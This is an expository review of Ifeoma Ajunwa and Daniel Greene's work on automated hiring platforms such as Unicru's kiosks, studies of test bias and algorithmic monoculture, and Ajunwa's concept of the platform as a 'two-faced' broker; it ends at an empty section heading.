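# Ifeoma Ajunwa and Daniel Greene on hiring platforms as labor intermediaries

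## How hiring software came between employers and applicants

An automated hiring platform is software that takes job applications and screens, scores or sorts the applicants for the employer. American retail chains were installing such software in their stores by the end of the 1990s, and most large firms now use some form of it. *Platforms at Work* (2019), a chapter by the legal scholar and sociologist Ifeoma Ajunwa and the information scholar Daniel Greene, treats these platforms as a new kind of intermediary between employers and workers. In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), Ajunwa describes the platform as a broker that seems to serve both sides while working for the employer and itself.

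### Intermediaries before software

Third parties operated in the labor market long before computers. In his introduction to *Studies of Labor Market Intermediation*, the economist David Autor (2009) defines a labor market intermediary as an entity that comes between workers and firms and affects how they find each other, how the work gets done or how conflicts end. The definition covers employment agencies, temporary help firms, labor unions, headhunters, whom employers pay to find candidates, and, more loosely, the help-wanted pages of a newspaper. A textbook market, where information is complete and free, would not need intermediaries. They exist largely because searching takes time and money and because applicants know things about themselves that employers do not.

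Autor sorts intermediaries partly by how much choice each side has about taking part. On a job board such as Monster.com, applicants decide what to reveal and can embellish it, so employers have reason to discount what they read. Applicants have no such choice with an online database of criminal records, and Autor thinks this plausibly explains why opening those records has had a real effect on who finds work. A hiring platform is more like the database, because anyone who wants the job has to answer the questions that the employer and its vendor have chosen, although a personality test still depends on what the applicant is willing to admit.

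Some intermediaries have exploited the same ignorance that led job seekers to use them. Autor recounts that at the turn of the twentieth century, private employment agencies in the United States sent people to distant places where there was no work. Some colluded with employers who hired workers briefly and then dismissed them. State governments responded by opening free public employment offices, which probably drove many of the worst agencies out of business.

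Software reached much of the labor market through online job boards. According to *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen 2018), these boards charged less than newspapers for advertisements in the 1990s and made applying so easy that employers received far more applications than before, many from people without the qualifications they wanted. Employers bought applicant tracking systems to store and sort the applications. Tools that predict how an applicant will perform came later.

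Hourly workers in shops and restaurants often left within months. Employers rarely gave them formal tests, because training was short and bad hires soon left. In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2004) point out that a paper personality test would have measured the same things as a computerized one, but the cost of giving and scoring it may have put employers off. Giving the test on a machine at the front of the store removed most of that cost.

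### What Unicru's system did

Unicru, a company in Beaverton, Oregon, dominated the market for these machines. It was founded in 1987 and traded as Decision Point Systems until it added a web version to its kiosks and took the new name. By then, according to InternetNews' *Decision Point Systems Gears Up for Hourly Clicks*, Toys R Us, Blockbuster Video and Target had been using its kiosks for over a year. InternetNews also reported that the company sold an assessment, a background check and a screen for hiring tax credits as one package, which reached the manager within ten minutes of the application.

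Applicants started at a small booth with a keypad and a screen. They entered their date of birth, Social Security number and work history, and agreed to a criminal background check. At the retail chain that Autor and Scarborough studied, they also authorized a search of a commercial database of retail offenders, then took a 100-item personality test that lasted about 20 minutes. The test drew on the five-factor model, a standard description of personality in psychology, and focused on conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion.

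The kiosk sent the answers to Unicru, whose computers processed them and returned two documents to the store by web page, email or fax. One was roughly a copy of the old paper form. The other, called a "Hiring Report", suggested interview questions and flagged possible problems, such as a criminal record or a failed drug test that the applicant had disclosed. It also showed the applicant's percentile on the test, color-coded red for the lowest quarter of scores, yellow for the next quarter and green for the upper half.

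Accounts differ on how much the manager could then still decide. Dixon (2003), in *Employment Application Kiosks and Sites*, a privacy study built around applications at Sports Authority stores, writes that red applicants were automatically discarded without an interview. Autor and Scarborough, who had the hiring records of the chain they studied, write that the chain strongly discouraged managers from hiring reds but allowed it. The accounts may differ because the software's clients set different rules. In practice the difference was small, since reds made up fewer than 1 percent of the chain's hires.

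The company's patent, *Electronic employee selection systems and methods*, traces back to an application of August 2000 and describes how software could score applicants. The system first collects applicants' answers before anyone hires them. It then records how long the people hired stayed, whether the employer fired them, and whether it would rehire them. Much of this can come from payroll data. A statistical model, such as a neural network, finds which answers correlate with which outcomes and uses those correlations to score the next applicant. Questions that don't predict outcomes are dropped, new ones are added, and the process repeats. An industrial psychologist may help write the questions, but the model can use correlations that a psychologist would not have expected. Because the patent covers a range of possible designs, it is better evidence of the general method than of what any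 one store installed.

That loop needed a lot of data, which Unicru had. An undated trade review, ERE's *online screening tools review the unicru hiring management system*, reported that the company's archive held 14.8 million applications and 1.7 million histories that ran from application to departure. The reviewers thought the hard part was persuading busy managers to enter the performance data. They also said that some contracts tied the fees employers paid Unicru to longer employee tenure or other improvements the employers wanted.

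Dixon's researchers found no privacy policy at any point in the kiosk application. The World Privacy Forum's *2003 Job Search Privacy Study* (2003) reproduces a consent screen that told applicants they could withdraw electronic consent to the background check but would then have to sign a paper form to continue. When the researchers asked store managers for that form, none could supply it.

### What vendors promised

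Speed was the easiest promise for hiring software vendors to keep. Blockbuster's time to hire fell from several weeks to 48 hours, according to the ERE review. Unicru also reported lower turnover in its press release *Research Confirms Electronic Workforce Selection and Hiring Systems Increase Median Employee Tenure* (2002). Its chief scientist, David Scarborough, analyzed nearly 500,000 hourly workers and found that median tenure was 42 percent longer, at 88 workdays rather than 62. The release compares people hired through the electronic system with people hired on paper, but does not explain how the analysis allowed for differences between employers or hiring years.

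Hiring software was also promoted as a way to avoid prejudice. Ajunwa quotes a 2001 *Chicago Tribune* article that describes artificial intelligence as "blind to things like color, age, sexual orientation". Rieke and Bogen heard much the same claim from vendors in 2018, and argue that it addresses only the prejudice of individual recruiters. A model trained on data about past employees can learn the inequalities of their workplace even if it has no data on anyone's race.

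In August 2006 Kronos, a Massachusetts company known for time clocks and for scheduling and payroll software, announced that it would buy Unicru for $150 million (Frauenheim, *Kronos Expands Offerings Following Unicru Acquisition*, 2006). The deal was complete by the following month, according to Retail IT Insights' *Kronos Broadens Presence In Human Capital Management Through Completion Of Unicru Acquisition* (2006). Unicru was by then in more than 29,000 hiring locations, according to Progressive Grocer's *Kronos to Buy Unicru to Add Hiring Management to Solution Mix*, and Kronos wanted to connect hiring decisions to employees' performance on the job. A single vendor could now hold both a worker's personality test and timesheet. Ajunwa and Greene use the wider term "work platform" for all such data systems for managing work, from hiring to scheduling and customer relations.

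### Did the test change who got hired?

The best evidence on the early kiosks comes from Autor and Scarborough's study, *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008). Both the test and the data belonged to Unicru, where Scarborough worked. Kronos had bought the company by the time of the study's final version. Autor obtained the records under an agreement that required only factual accuracy, and he chose the retail chain himself because of how it had introduced the kiosks.

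The chain, which the paper does not name, had 1,363 stores in 47 states, each with 10 to 20 workers who ran the checkout, stocked shelves and helped customers. Half of them left within 99 days. Until June 1999, applicants filled in a short paper form and a manager telephoned anyone who looked promising. Over the following year, the chain installed kiosks in different stores in different months, so the change in hiring at stores that had just received a kiosk could be compared with the change over the same months at stores still using paper. The main sample holds 33,924 hires, of whom 8,363 had taken the test.

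Workers hired with the test stayed an estimated 22 days longer, or about 12 percent of average tenure, in a comparison of hires within the same store that adjusted for the season and for trends in each state. The gain at the median was 8 or 9 days, roughly 10 percent. The effect is solid but much smaller than the 42 percent in Unicru's 2002 press release.

Managers might have skipped the test for candidates they already liked, which would distort the comparison. To check this, the authors estimated the effect based on when a kiosk arrived at a store, rather than on whether each worker had taken the test, and the result barely changed. Tenure was not already rising at stores about to get a kiosk.

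Minority hiring did not measurably fall, even though Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower than White applicants, by 0.19 and 0.12 standard deviations on average, and managers hired almost no one from the bottom quarter. The estimated change in each group's share of hires was below half a percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tenure rose by about 23 days for both Black and White hires and by 13 days for Hispanic hires, a difference that could be due to chance.

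The explanation lies in what managers knew before the test arrived. Autor and Scarborough model an employer who estimates an applicant's productivity by combining three pieces of information:

estimate = (h₀μ + h₁i + h₂s) / (h₀ + h₁ + h₂)

Here μ is the average productivity of the applicant's group, i is the impression from the interview and s is the test score. Each h is the precision of that piece of information, so a noisy signal counts for less. Before the test, h₂ is zero. Adding the test increases the denominator, which reduces the weight on the group average. With the estimated variances for this chain, that weight falls from about 61 percent to 49 percent. Managers rely a little less on their beliefs about the group and a little more on information about the individual applicant. If anything, this slightly helps the group with the lower average.

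A gap in test scores reduces a group's hiring only if the test is harsher on that group than the manager's judgment already was. The authors call this added harshness relative bias. Without it, the test mostly replaces weaker candidates with stronger ones within each group, and the racial mix stays about the same. But the mix would also stay about the same if the test and the interviews were equally unfair. An unchanged mix therefore shows that the testing kiosk did not make matters worse, but it does not show how fair hiring was before.

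Autor and Scarborough try to close that gap by simulating six combinations of biased and unbiased tests and interviews. The data fit only the combination in which neither is biased and White applicants are more productive on average. This is the weaker part of the paper, because "productive" means staying in the job, which depends on the store as well as the worker. Comparing workers within the same store removes about 40 percent of the racial difference in tenure, so a good part of the difference comes from which stores people worked in. A test can also predict tenure accurately and still penalize applicants for where they live. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer whose best predictor of tenure was distance from work, which was also strongly correlated with race.

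The study also covers one fixed questionnaire at one chain that paid mostly the minimum wage, where a manager still met applicants and decided whom to hire.

### From questionnaires to recorded interviews

Later systems do more, at more stages of hiring. Rieke and Bogen found that by 2018 predictive software was helping to decide who saw a job advertisement, ranking résumés, running chatbot conversations and scoring games that applicants played in place of a test. It rarely made the final offer, but it often rejected applicants automatically. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with a commercial platform, examines newer recorded interviews. Applicants answer set questions on audio or video with no interviewer present, and software can score their open-ended spoken answers, whereas a Unicru kiosk scored a questionnaire.

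They are also far more common. Avery and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of US firms, and between 94 and 98 percent of the Fortune 500, use AI-based tools somewhere in recruitment. Those figures count any such use, so they do not show how many firms let software reject applicants.

In their own experiment with more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs, asking for a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, before any scoring took place. Asking for a live online interview cut it by 17 points. Autor and Scarborough could not measure a similar effect because the chain had not kept the applications from the months when it was introducing the kiosks.

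## What the 2019 chapter studied and found

In *Platforms at Work*, Ajunwa and Greene examine the first generation of hiring software, the kiosks and web forms of the 1990s and early 2000s, as a case study for a larger research program on work platforms.

Sociologists of work have long studied how changes in labor markets and companies affect what people experience at work, while research on platforms developed among scholars of media and communication. In an extract from the chapter, published as a news item by Greene's college at the University of Maryland (UMD iSchool, 2019), Ajunwa and Greene propose studying platforms with the sociologists' concepts and methods. The change of field matters because employers hold a kind of power that social networks lack. People who dislike a social network's terms can stay away without losing much, but an applicant who refuses the terms of a hiring form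 gives up the job.

The chapter defines a platform as a digital intermediary that takes data from one party through "pre-set interfaces and structured protocols", processes them with proprietary algorithms and passes the sorted results to another party. This definition appears in a review of the field by McDonald, Damarin and Membrez-Weiler (2023), *Organizational perspectives on digital labor market intermediaries*. Unicru's kiosks fit it closely. A website that only displays job advertisements is still a labor market intermediary, but not a platform in this sense. Under this definition, data go from applicant to employer, and the platform need not give the applicant any information in return.

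### How the authors read their sources

Ajunwa and Greene collected 135 texts from the trade press, the popular press and corporate archives. Ajunwa later wrote that these traced the development of hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006, the year Kronos bought Unicru. She and Greene read the texts in two ways.

Critical discourse analysis examines how a text's wording presents a social arrangement and whose interests that wording serves. A researcher reading a vendor's brochure this way asks what the vendor described as the problem, whom it blamed and what it left out. The brochures and articles presented hiring software as a cure for prejudice that worked by "replacing messy human decisions with a neutral technical process", a phrase Ajunwa quotes from the chapter.

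In affordance critique, researchers examine the product's features instead. An affordance is an action that a technology's design makes possible or easy for a given user. McDonald and colleagues give the example of a stethoscope, which lets a doctor listen to a heart and a bank robber listen to the lock of a safe. A feature can also help some users while hindering others. A poster with medical advice is useless to people who cannot read its language. Researchers applying this method to a hiring form examine what each field or menu lets the employer do and what it stops the applicant from doing.

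Using both methods let Ajunwa and Greene distinguish what vendors claimed from what their products allowed. But Ajunwa describes the features they studied as "advertised features", so much of the evidence about the products also came from texts. Such texts can show how a vendor designed a form and what it told its customers, but not how many managers used a feature or how many good applicants a form turned away. Vendors also had a strong incentive to make their software sound powerful, as in Unicru's press release on tenure, so a critic who relies on these texts may overrate it.

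The only research Ajunwa and Greene did outside the archive was a survey of the top twenty private employers in the Fortune 500, mostly retailers. They found that applicants for these companies' retail jobs had to apply online, where software would sort them first. In a later blog post, *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons*, Ajunwa calls the survey informal and says "most" of the twenty used such software.

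### Applying to Target

The extract published by UMD iSchool describes applying for a job at a Target department store. Applicants spend hours on an online form. They enter their work history, personal details and the hours they can work, agree to background checks, and take long tests of personality and skills. The pages carry Target's logo and colors, but Equifax, the consumer credit reporting company, built the system, which sorts applicants by Target's criteria. Applicants mostly choose from preset menus. One of the few places they can write freely is the work history page, which allows 32 characters to describe each past job.

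Ajunwa and Greene call this arrangement platform authoritarianism. The platform restricts what applicants can do and gives employers new abilities, and applicants must use it in the way its form requires or lose the chance of work. Ajunwa had already used the term more broadly in *The Rise of Platform Authoritarianism* (2018), which begins with a job advertisement that the software company HubSpot showed only to Facebook users aged 27 to 40. The essay then discusses scheduling systems such as Kronos's, which can leave employees with erratic shifts and no guaranteed hours. In all these cases, people depend on a system whose terms they cannot change, and they cannot see how it uses their data.

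A form can exclude people without scoring them. *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021), a law review article by Ajunwa, describes a mother who wants a retail job and can work from nine to three on weekdays. When she enters those hours, the form marks the section incomplete and she can't continue, so she gives up. Ajunwa cites the 2019 chapter for this problem. In her other example, a man of 53 needs to enter the year he finished college, but the menu goes back only to 2000. If both abandon their applications, the system may keep no record that they tried, which would make the exclusion very hard to prove.

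The word "authoritarianism" may seem too strong, since employers also wrote the questions on paper forms and no applicant negotiated them, but on paper a person could leave a line blank, add a note in the margin or explain the problem to the manager. A required field on a screen removes those options. Ajunwa answers the complaint that none of this is new by quoting the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argues that the useful question about a technology is what it makes more pervasive or central than before. A harder problem is that the term attributes the power to the platform. In the Target example, Equifax built the form but Target set the terms, so much of what the applicant faces is the employer's ordinary power over hiring, exercised through a vendor's software.

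The Target form was also stricter than many others. For *Essential Work*, a study for the research group Upturn, Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied once to each of 15 companies with more than 200,000 US employees. Between January 2020 and March 2021, they applied for entry-level jobs under an author's real name, with a generic résumé, and recorded each step. Ten of the companies accepted an uploaded résumé and cover letter. Only five set tests in the online application, and Target was not one of them. Target may have changed its form after the chapter described it, or tested applicants only for certain jobs.

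### Five affordances for managers

The chapter mainly finds that work platforms offer management five things. The first is structured data, which managers can collect in fixed fields and move around the organization. A recruiter can filter thousands of applications by the same few answers and pass the data on without retyping it. Applicants, however, cannot mention anything the form has no field for. FedEx gave Rieke and colleagues a list of skills and let them choose up to 50, including "Commanding influence" and "Genuinely caring". It is hard to see how anyone could answer that with confidence. Employers can lose too, because keyword searches, as McDonald and colleagues point out, miss qualified people who use a different word for the same skill.

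Platforms also make people's activity inside and outside the workplace legible, giving managers data on things they would not otherwise have seen. In the Upturn study, companies asked for consent to a drug test in 11 of the 15 applications and to a background check in six, before anyone had offered an interview. Background reports sometimes match a record to the wrong person, and applicants bear the risk of such mistakes. The researchers could not see which checks the companies later ran.

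Information asymmetry is the easiest of the five to observe from the applicant's side. Almost every employer in the study asked when the applicant could work, but only two gave the times of the available shifts. Three asked how much the applicant wanted to earn without indicating what the job paid. Applicants have to guess, which gives them a reason to promise more hours or ask for less money than they would like. None of the employers said whether the applicant's qualifications suited the job. Only Walmart reported any test result, telling the applicant that they had failed but not which test.

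The chapter calls the fourth affordance an "ecosystem" design, in which a main system supports small applications for particular purposes. Workday, one of the largest vendors of applicant tracking systems, lets employers replace its standard features with those of partner companies, so a manager can add a background check or a personality test without changing the whole system. Applicants see one employer's website and may not know which other companies are handling their answers. Rieke and colleagues identified some of those companies only by recording the web traffic. They conclude that a tracking system cannot usefully be judged in the abstract, because so much depends on how each employer sets it up. This makes it difficult to say what platforms do in general, since two employers with the same software may treat the same person quite differently.

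Finally, platforms standardize management techniques across workplaces. Walmart and CVS both used a test called "Describe Your Approach", with identical instructions and slightly different questions. Standardization lets a head office apply one procedure in every store, and lets a vendor sell that procedure to many companies. Applicants benefit less from trying elsewhere, since the next employer may ask the same questions. Standardization can also take discretion away from the local managers who do the hiring, as it did at the chain that Autor and Scarborough studied, so those managers do not always share in what management gains from a platform.

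*Platforms at Work* concludes that the five together present workers as "fungible human capital", meaning that they are interchangeable. Fixed fields reduce people to comparable records, and data from outside the workplace add to those records. Applicants know too little about the job to bargain over how they appear. Add-on applications extend the same treatment to scheduling and other tasks, and common techniques make a record from one workplace usable in the next. Managers can then think of workers as available on demand and easy to move between tasks and organizations. The argument explains how the software could encourage this view, but neither the archive nor Upturn's applications can show whether managers came to hold it. That would take interviews or observation.

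### When many employers use one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence on standardization. They studied what happens when many employers use the same or similar screening software, a condition called algorithmic monoculture. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

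Applicants played 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were the same for every position. The company stored the results and reused them if the applicant applied for another position within 330 days. A separate model for each client role turned the results into a score between 0 and 1, and the software recommended people who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58.2 percent of a position's applicants. Employers were very likely to reject the others, though the researchers did not have data on the final hiring decisions.

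To measure whether the same people kept failing, the researchers compared the data with what would happen if each result were independent of the last. Suppose an applicant tries k positions, and position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants. The chance of failing at all of them is then:

P(no recommendation) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

If every position recommended 58.2 percent of its applicants, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation, but 10 percent got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got none, while the same rough calculation gives far below 1 percent. The paper's own baseline uses each position's actual recommendation rate, and the observed share of people rejected everywhere exceeded that baseline at every number of applications.

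Some of that excess would arise without any monoculture, because people differ in ability and employers who judged them separately would still often reject the same ones. The researchers reply with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large companies. The rejections closely matched the independent baseline. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that make separate employers agree, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted performance.

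A vendor can also link employers directly. In the data, 42 models served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies sharing a model would receive the same score twice. Few people did this, and most applicants encountered pymetrics only once. When the researchers had 495 models score a random sample of 939 people, everyone received at least 52 recommendations. In a further simulation, people applied to a more realistic range of positions, and they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

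Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. That gap passes the "four-fifths rule", under which US agencies look more closely when one group's selection rate falls below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and averaging across employers had hidden failures in individual positions. Among positions with enough data, 10.6 percent failed the test for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, even after a correction for testing so many positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all the applications that Black applicants submitted. For Asian applicants, 5.3 percent of positions failed, and these received about 15 percent of their applications.

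About 60 percent of applicants had no race on record, and the researchers think this makes their figures too low. A failed four-fifths test can start an investigation but does not establish that an employer broke the law. Systems that read résumés may also behave differently from systems that score games. Even so, the study supports the chapter's claim about standardization with results for the same person at several employers, which the chapter's archive could not provide.

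### "Clone your best people"

Ajunwa sums up the chapter's conclusion about bias by writing that "algorithmic specification of 'fit' can itself become a vehicle for bias". The most striking evidence comes from Unicru's instruction manuals, which encouraged employers to "clone your best people" by identifying the existing employees with high sales. In her blog post, Ajunwa attributes a slightly longer version, "clone your best, most reliable people", to advertisements for the first automated hiring system. The difference in source matters a little because a manual is written for people who already have the product, while an advertisement mostly shows how the vendor hoped to sell it.

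If a company's best-rated employees are mostly White men, software that looks for similar people may favor White men. Human recruiters also hire for fit, and 60 percent of those in a 2016 industry survey put cultural fit among the most important factors in their decisions. Ajunwa argues that a person can drop a plainly irrelevant criterion, while software applies it to everyone as a fixed rule. She cites an employment lawyer's account of a résumé screening tool that treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the best signs of future performance. The lawyer's client decided not to use the tool, so the case shows what such software can learn but not that anyone was denied a job because of it. In a more serious case, Amazon's engineers trained a recruiting system mainly on men's résumés and found within a year that it favored men and marked down résumés containing the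 word "women's". Amazon abandoned the system.

Ajunwa also reports counterevidence from a study in which a screening algorithm favored "nontraditional" candidates more than human screeners did, and she says she does not aim to settle whether software or people are more biased. Unicru's slogan also describes its software poorly. The company's patent describes predicting outcomes such as length of employment, which differs from matching applicants to a chosen group of employees. Autor and Scarborough found no measurable fall in minority hiring after the kiosks arrived.

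The pymetrics models come closer to cloning than that patent does. For each role, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database, based on the games they played. The model picks out traits that set those employees apart, whether or not the traits help them do the job. Clients also influenced the result mainly by choosing the employees. pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model, but some positions still failed the four-fifths test. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed the models, so they cannot say whether the choice of employees caused those failures or whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well.

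## The platform as a two-faced broker

An employer that buys hiring software can often choose the questions and how the software ranks the answers, while applicants decide only how to answer. In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, Ajunwa bases her theory of the platform's position on this difference. She calls the platform a tertius bifrons, or "two-faced third", a broker that serves itself and the employer while appearing to serve the applicant too. The idea extends more than a century of sociological work on what happens when a third party joins two others.

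### Brokers in sociology

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that three parties can form kinds of relationship that two cannot. In *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, an English collection of his work, he describes three positions the third party can take. A mediator helps the other two settle a dispute, and must be either indifferent to what divides them or equally attached to both. A tertius gaudens, or "third who enjoys", profits from their rivalry. In the last position, divide and rule, the third party deliberately sets the other two against each other.

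Simmel's largest example of a tertius gaudens, or "third who enjoys," is the buying public, because sellers compete for its money. If the sellers joined forces, they would gain the advantage. An employer with hundreds of applicants is in much the same position as those buyers. On Simmel's terms, then, the tertius gaudens in hiring may be the employer, and the software mostly adds more competing applicants. Simmel also noticed that recommendations often fail when they pass through several people, because the feeling that made them persuasive gets lost, and a form with 32 characters for each past job has a similar effect.

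Ajunwa names two kinds of broker, tertius gaudens and tertius iungens ("the third who joins"), and credits both to Simmel, but David Obstfeld introduced the second in 2005. His paper, *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation*, contrasted it with network research that emphasized brokers who gain by playing people off against one another. He surveyed professionals who designed cars for a Detroit manufacturer. Those more inclined to connect their colleagues were more involved in innovation, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article, so a broker who joins people may also benefit.

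Ajunwa takes her definition of brokerage from the sociologist Peter Marsden, who wrote in 1982 that brokers make transactions possible between people who lack access to one another or do not trust one another. In hiring, applicants often cannot reach the manager, and managers often doubt what applicants write about themselves. But where a platform's form is the only way to apply, the platform helps create the lack of access that it then helps applicants overcome. In her blog post on the tertius bifrons, Ajunwa recalls that an unknown job seeker could once win over a manager in person.

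Obstfeld lists four things a broker can do:

- coordinate or carry information between parties who have no immediate prospect of meeting
- keep the parties apart and exploit the separation
- introduce them, or strengthen a tie they already have, and then step back
- bring them together and remain essential to coordinating them

He counts the last two as forms of tertius iungens, one brief and one sustained.

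### Ajunwa's argument

Ajunwa thinks hiring platforms do the last of these, because they continuously parse résumés before employers receive them. Under Obstfeld's scheme, that would make them brokers who join. She puts them in a category of their own for two reasons. First, employers can have a platform customized but applicants cannot, which shows that it serves employers' interests. Second, the platform looks like a convenience to both sides, which she argues leads applicants to trust it more than they should. She had earlier used "platform authoritarianism" to describe the power to dictate terms to applicants. With "tertius bifrons", she adds that the platform conceals whom those terms serve.

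As far as the published record shows, the term is Ajunwa's alone. She introduces it in the 2020 article with the words "I term" and cites Simmel and Obstfeld there, not her chapter with Greene. The abstract of *Platforms at Work* calls work platforms intermediaries but does not use the term.

Ajunwa is inconsistent about who benefits. In both the article and the blog post, she writes that the platform works for the employer and for itself, since it has an interest in keeping its coordinating role. But in the blog post she also says that hiring systems work "for the benefit of the employer alone". The first version is more careful, because a vendor can prosper while serving employers badly. In January and February 2026, investigators for Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* submitted identical applications to two recruitment systems, Manatal and Talenteria, and got inconsistent match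 scores from both. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Both systems also systematically favored AI-written résumés over human-written ones. An employer that relies on such scores may be losing good applicants without knowing it.

### One application, step by step

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, describe a real hiring process in enough detail to show who controls each stage. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, hires customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The intermediary between applicants and employers therefore includes human recruiters as well as software.

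Suppose a woman sees one of these jobs advertised on Facebook and fills in a short online form. An algorithm gives her an "engagement score", which rises with the amount of detail she provides, and screens her out if she falls below the firm's threshold. Short answers can therefore rule her out before anyone has asked about her experience. She knows only what she typed and whether the firm invites her to interview.

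If she passes, a recruiter or an AI voice agent called Anna interviews her by phone for 10 to 20 minutes. Both follow the firm's guide, which covers up to 14 topics, starting with where she lives and what shifts she can work. The agent says at once that it is an AI and that a human recruiter will make the decision. She gets the most information near the end, when she hears more about the job and can ask questions.

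She then takes a 30-minute test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviews the recording, the transcript and her test results, rates the interview on a three-point scale and briefly explains the rating in writing. The recruiter also considers how likely she is to quit and whether the pay she expects fits the range on offer. If she is suitable and a client has a matching vacancy, she gets an offer by email. If no vacancy matches, the firm keeps her in its system and may contact her later, which is the lasting coordinating role Ajunwa has in mind.

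The client company receives an applicant only after she has accepted an offer, and can then run its own medical and other checks before training begins. It never deals with the people the firm turned down, so it depends on the firm's judgment about them. The firm's rules, shaped by the clients' job requirements, govern the process from the first form to the offer. The applicant contributes answers and a few questions. That part of Ajunwa's description fits well.

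### How well Facebook fits

Ajunwa's example is Facebook's advertising system. She writes that her category "rings true" in light of a class action against the company. The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook used its members' information to build "affinity groups" and "lookalike audiences", which let employers aim job advertisements at certain kinds of people. Members had provided that information expecting Facebook to improve their experience of the site. In Ajunwa's account, this use of their information benefited Facebook and the employers, but not necessarily the members.

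The example illustrates the two faces well, since Facebook offered its members a service and had a separate business with advertisers, but it illustrates a hiring platform less well. In their 2018 report for Upturn, Rieke and Bogen put advertising platforms and job boards in a separate category, "digital sourcing platforms". A member who never sees an advertisement has not applied for anything or been rejected through a form, and she and the employer may never learn of each other. This resembles the first of Obstfeld's four strategies, carrying information between parties who will not meet, more than the lasting coordination that Ajunwa attributes to hiring platforms. The case also rests on allegations, so it shows how a two-faced broker could operate but does not prove that Facebook was one.

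### Staffing agencies came first

The category may not be new, since employers have long paid third parties to find workers. Bidwell and Fernandez-Mateo's *Three's a Crowd?* (2008) analyzes temporary help agencies as triads and, like Ajunwa, starts from Simmel. The agency is the worker's legal employer, while the client supervises the work and often makes the final choice among candidates.

Temp agencies also claim to charge workers "no fees", which Gonos disputes in *Fee-Splitting Revisited*. He traces the claim to changes in the legal definitions of "fee" and "employment agency" that the industry won by lobbying, and argues that the older fees survived in how agencies set wages. In *Who pays the price of brokerage?*, Fernandez-Mateo (2007) likewise asks how a staffing firm's pricing can transfer constraints from one party to another. If Gonos is right, brokers were presenting themselves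 differently to workers and clients decades before anyone sold hiring software.

Sociologists also had finer categories than the two Ajunwa starts from. Gould and Fernandez (1989) distinguish five broker roles by which groups the broker and the two parties belong to. A gatekeeper, as LibreTexts' *Brokerage* explains, belongs to one group and controls outsiders' access to it. A liaison connects two groups and belongs to neither. A software vendor is formally a liaison, an outside company with no stake in which applicant is hired, but it acts as the employer's gatekeeper. Much of what Ajunwa means by two-faced can be described in these terms. Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis (2014), in *Brokerage as a process*, also argue that brokers' strategies occur in many combinations, so a broker could connect people while favoring one of them.

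The best reply is that applicants on a platform lack the bargaining power of temp workers. Bidwell and Fernandez-Mateo find that each party in a triad can use its tie to one of the others as a resource, so workers may draw on their relationship with the agency to get better terms from the client, or the reverse. Agencies also have reasons to keep good workers. *Relationship Duration and Returns to Brokerage in the Staffing Sector*, a study of an information technology staffing firm, shows that the firm charged clients more, and kept a larger share of the price, when it had a long relationship with the worker. A hiring platform usually has no such reason to care about a particular applicant, who cannot threaten to take her skills to another agency. This difference is real, but it concerns the applicant's weakness more than the broker's two faces. Tertius bifrons is best read as a useful name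 for an old arrangement that software has made more one-sided.

### Whether applicants are fooled

Ajunwa bases her argument on how platforms present themselves and does not survey applicants about their beliefs. Armstrong and Metaxa (2025), in *Navigating Automated Hiring*, surveyed 448 computer science students at three universities in Philadelphia. The students read 15 descriptions of a hiring process, each pairing a coding test, a résumé review or an interview with one of five levels of automation, from human review alone to AI alone. They rated how fair each process was and whether they would want an employer to evaluate them that way.

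The students rated AI evaluation as less fair than human evaluation, and both their fairness ratings and their willingness to be evaluated fell as automation increased. They minded AI less for coding tests than for behavioral interviews. Many also tried to work around the software. Students who used referrals more, and those from richer families, were more likely to report job offers, while adding keywords to a résumé or practicing on free coding tests had no significant association with offers. These are correlations, and a student with good referrals may have had other advantages. Still, the students' low fairness ratings and attempts to work around the software suggest that they had not been lulled into trusting it.

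Ajunwa has a good answer to part of this. The survey told students where AI was involved, which real applicants often don't know. It also didn't ask whose interests students thought the software served, and she says platforms mislead applicants about this. Computing students are likely to know more about automation than people applying for shop work, and the invitation told them the study was about fairness. Presentation can also affect how people feel about a rejection. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organization.

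Another problem is that some applicants may not see a broker at all. Target's application form carried the store's logo, but Equifax had built the system. An applicant who believes she is dealing directly with Target cannot mistake the broker for her ally, because she does not know it is there. She may have even less chance to object to a hidden third party, but "two-faced" describes it poorly. Deception is the part of the concept with the least evidence, and Ajunwa's point about control would hold without it, because an applicant who knows exactly whom the form serves still has to fill it in.

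### Whether only the employer gains

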